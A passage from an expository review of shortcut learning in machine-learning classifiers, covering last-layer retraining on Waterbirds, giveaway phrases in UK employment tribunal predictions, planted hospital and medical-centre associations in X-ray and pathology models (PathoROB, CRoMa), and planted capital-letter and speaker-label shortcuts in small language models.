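The last row suggests that worst-group accuracy can be low even when a network has not learned the shortcut. A network trained on grey backgrounds had no opportunity to learn that water goes with waterbirds, yet it scored only 75.2% on the usual images, close to the 73.8% from the network trained with the 95% association. The unfamiliar backgrounds were apparently enough to disrupt it. It is fairer to compare the 73.8% with the 91.9% from balanced training, where the network saw the same kinds of background without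 the association.

If the useful information is already in the representation, refitting the last layer should repair the predictor:

1. Freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups.
3. Fit a new last layer to these images, using ordinary logistic regression.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that this matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks, including methods that retrain the whole network.

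The Waterbirds networks had started from weights learned on everyday photographs, so they might have been able to recognise birds before training on this dataset. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch, using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object to identify in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the target in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new linear classifier on the same representation could still identify the harder object accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. For cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn than a 0 or a 1, the new classifier was accurate only if the network's training data included some mismatched images.

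A representation can therefore contain the genuine signal even when the predictor relies on the shortcut. Failing a reversal test is evidence against the predictor, so someone using a foundation model should try refitting the last layer on balanced data before discarding the representation. Success after refitting doesn't show that the original predictor was sound.

When researchers can't reverse a cue, they can sometimes compare test cases with and without it. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, predicted the outcomes of claims in UK employment tribunals from summaries of the judgments. Judges write their judgments after deciding the case, so phrases such as "claimant failed to" can give away the result. Experts found giveaways in 289 of the 1,128 test claims, and nearly all the standard classifiers did better on those claims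 than on the rest.

| Three-word phrases available to the classifier | F1, averaged over outcomes |
|---|---|
| All | 62.3% |
| All in training, 200 giveaways masked in the test | 60.9% |
| All except the 200 giveaways, after retraining | 61.6% |
| Only the 200 giveaways | 56.1% |

The classifier could get most of its performance from the giveaways alone, but it could also do nearly as well without them. The second result may overstate the legitimate signal, because the remaining text probably contained other giveaways. A language model chose the 200 phrases, and a law professor who reviewed a sample of 30 agreed with its judgements only 53% of the time.

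### Planting an association of known strength

Zech and colleagues also ran an early planted-association experiment. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
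|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% interval around 0.641, for example, runs from 0.552 to 0.730. But the same pattern appeared whichever hospital had the higher pneumonia rate, so chance is a less likely explanation.

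The method has since become a standard test of pathology foundation models, which turn small image tiles of tissue into vectors. Medical centres stain and scan tissue differently, and the representations encode these differences. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found this in all ten models they tested. When a classifier built on one of the models got a cancer type wrong, it was often because the image was similar to images of other cancer types from the same centre.

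PathoROB, a benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, measures how much damage this can do. It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its sweep works like this:

1. Freeze the foundation model and select training tiles so that the class, such as tumour or normal, is independent of the centre.
2. Fit a linear probe for the class.
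3. Test the probe on balanced tiles from the same centres, and on tiles from centres it has never seen.
4. Repeat with a stronger and stronger association between class and centre, until each class comes from different centres.

The number of training tiles stays the same throughout, as do the shares from each class and each centre. Cramér's V measures the association on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (complete). With two equally common classes and two equally large centres, the training data for 400 images would look like this:

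| Cramér's V | Tumour, centre A | Tumour, centre B | Normal, centre A | Normal, centre B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

PathoROB's original score is the average percentage fall in accuracy across the sweep. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out a flaw in it. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.79 are both about 17%, but in a task with two classes the first probe is now guessing and the second is still useful. They instead divide the change by the performance above chance:

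g(V) = (accuracy at V − accuracy at 0) / (accuracy at 0 − chance)

At V = 1, this gives −1.00 for the first probe and −0.35 for the second. The overall score is the area under g as V goes from 0 to 1. For example, if accuracy falls linearly from 0.90 to 0.70, g ends at −0.50 and the score is −0.25. Four models that represent whole slides of prostate tissue scored between −0.065 and −0.245 on the centres used in training.

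### Forecasting the damage from the frozen representation

A sweep requires fitting many probes, so Grisi and colleagues developed a measure that needs none, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa). For each tile, CRoMa compares two average distances: d(class), the distance to the five nearest tiles of the same class from other centres, and d(centre), the distance to the five nearest tiles of a different class from the same centre.

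margin = (d(centre) − d(class)) / (d(centre) + d(class))

Suppose a tumour tile from centre A is 0.2 away from the nearest tumour tiles from other centres and 0.3 away from the nearest normal tiles from centre A. Its margin is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin would mean that the tile is closer to normal tiles from its own centre than to tumour tiles from other centres, so centre affects its position more than tissue type does.

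The older Robustness Index, from de Jong and colleagues, counts these two kinds of tile among a fixed number of nearest neighbours. Many tiles have neither kind among those neighbours, so the index excludes them, whereas CRoMa gives every tile a score. On Camelyon, a set of 20,400 tiles from breast cancer patients' lymph nodes, between 10% and 46% of tiles contributed to the index, depending on the model.

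The median margins of 20 pathology models on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. A model's accuracy at recognising tumours was a poor indicator of its margin. CONCH and Hibou-L both reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971, but CONCH's median margin was 0.20 and Hibou-L's was −0.44. Even the best models had some tiles with negative margins.

Models with higher margins lost less performance in the sweep. The rank correlations were 0.88, 0.93 and 0.93 on the three datasets when the test tiles came from the training centres, and 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77 when they came from unseen centres. The correlations are lower for unseen centres because scores there also depend on how well the probe transfers to a new centre. For two of the datasets, the researchers computed the margins on the same tiles they used for the training-centre sweep, which may have raised the correlations. The third dataset used different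 tiles, and its correlation was still 0.93.

A simpler measure, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier at identifying the centre, would probably predict the damage almost as well. Its rank correlation with the median margin on Camelyon was −0.94. This is consistent with the earlier finding that an encoded confounder need not be used, because every probe in the sweep learns from the same planted association, so the models differ mainly in how easy the centre is to use. ShorT produced a similar pattern within a single dataset. CRoMa has the advantage of identifying individual tiles at risk, which an overall accuracy can't do.

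Both measures require the confounder to be labelled, and the researchers say that CRoMa doesn't replace testing at outside hospitals. Removing the confounder's influence is also difficult. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues standardised the stain colours and corrected the representations for differences between centres, but performance still dropped across centres. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), fine-tuning raised the average Robustness Index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, with little loss of tissue information.

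### Capital letters and speaker labels

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) planted shortcuts in the training data of two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one experiment, Singh put a chosen share of the negative sentences in capitals and the same share of the positive sentences in lower case. The clean test set did not have these changes.

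Llama got 93.2% of the clean sentences right when its training data had no planted shortcut, but only 49.0% when 99% of the training sentences had it. Gemma fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The clean set is a harsher test than it sounds because the sentences in this dataset are all in lower case, so every clean negative sentence has the cue for a positive one. A model that relied only on capitals would call every clean sentence positive and get about half of them right, as Llama did.

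The damage may also depend on the number of counterexamples in the training data, not just their share. This sweep used 2,000 training sentences, so a 99% shortcut left about 20 unaltered. In a later experiment with 10,000 sentences and the same percentage, Llama reached 69.6% on clean sentences, but Gemma barely improved, from 60.2% to 61.2%.

To predict this damage from the representation, Singh measured "entanglement", the absolute cosine similarity between the weights of a sentiment probe and those of a shortcut probe. Wong and colleagues used a similar comparison for ultrasound. A second planted shortcut put "Speaker 1:" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. The table shows the results with 10,000 training sentences and a 99% shortcut. The gap is the accuracy on sentences with the shortcut minus the accuracy on clean ones.

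| Shortcut | Model | Clean accuracy | Gap (points) | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 30.2 | 0.284 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 37.4 | 0.225 |
| Speaker label | Llama | 86.0% | 14.0 | 0.007 |
| Speaker label | Gemma | 88.2% | 11.5 | 0.009 |

Singh treats the speaker label as a shortcut that is easy to read from the representation but does limited harm, as its low entanglement would predict. The results only partly support this. A 14-point gap is substantial for an entanglement near zero, and in the smaller sweep Llama's gap was about 30 points. For capitals, Gemma had the larger gap but the lower entanglement. The earlier example with two uncorrelated directions showed that two predictors can have weights at right angles and still give closely related scores.

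The gap for speaker labels could also be due to the unfamiliar format of the clean sentences, since nearly all the training sentences began with a label and the clean ones had none. Swapping the two labels in the test would keep the format and reverse the association.

Singh also tried to repair the models by penalising entanglement during training. This raised clean accuracy for capitals and for a shortcut based on word overlap between two sentences, but not for speaker labels. All four reported improvements were exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence, so the result needs replication.

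### What a drop can and cannot show

At a real hospital, many things change together. In the invented study of 2,000 people, one rule predicts heart disease from whether a person is over 60, and another from whether they have an irregular heartbeat. The table gives the AUCs of both rules at three new hospitals.

| Patients at the new hospital | Age rule | Heartbeat rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in the study | 0.69 | 0.70 |
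| All over 60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Same ages, but 30% of the healthy have an irregular heartbeat | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Only the test at the second hospital reveals the shortcut. At the first, age predicts heart disease just as it did in the study, so the age rule passes. At the third, other conditions also cause irregular heartbeats, so the rule based on them gets worse, even though they are a real sign of heart disease.

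A real drop in performance can also be hard to interpret. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* describes a detector whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. The researchers considered date, vaccination, age, sex and disease severity as possible reasons. Any of these could change how the disease looks or how hard the cases are, so the AUC could have fallen even if the detector had not used a shortcut.

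Label quality also affects the measured score. If a predictor has an AUC of 0.90 and the new hospital's data has equal numbers of ill and healthy people, randomly mislabelling 10% of each group lowers the measured AUC to 0.82. Better labels raise the score, which could hide the failure of a shortcut. A pneumonia detector for children scored 5 to 11% higher on outside X-rays, which *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* attributes to closer agreement among the people who labelled them.

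A stable score is evidence only against shortcuts that would have stopped working under the new conditions. *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* reports an AUC of 0.89 for a model that assesses images of the larynx, and 0.85 and 0.88 on images from Greece and Spain. This makes a shortcut based on one hospital's equipment less likely, but the model could still be using signs of age that are similar in all three places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so even the AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may come partly from shortcuts. Signs of treatment can also work as shortcuts at new hospitals, since doctors everywhere use chest tubes for collapsed lungs.

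Researchers can rule out many other explanations for a drop in performance by planting an association in the training data. All the probes in a PathoROB sweep are tested on the same images with the same labels, so different patients or noisier data can't explain why a probe trained at V = 1 does worse than one trained at V = 0. The method also works for age. Researchers can strengthen the link between age and disease in the training data, then test on people for whom age doesn't predict disease, without needing a hospital where the link is naturally absent.

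At V = 1, the training data contain no tumours from centre B, which could account for some of the loss. Training a probe on both classes from centre A alone and testing it on centre B would measure that effect.

The sweep also trains new probes, so it measures how vulnerable a representation is to a named shortcut, not whether an existing predictor relies on that shortcut. The result at V = 1 can greatly exaggerate the practical risk. In the invented study, Cramér's V between heart disease and being over 60 is only about 0.25, so the loss near V = 0.25 is the relevant one.
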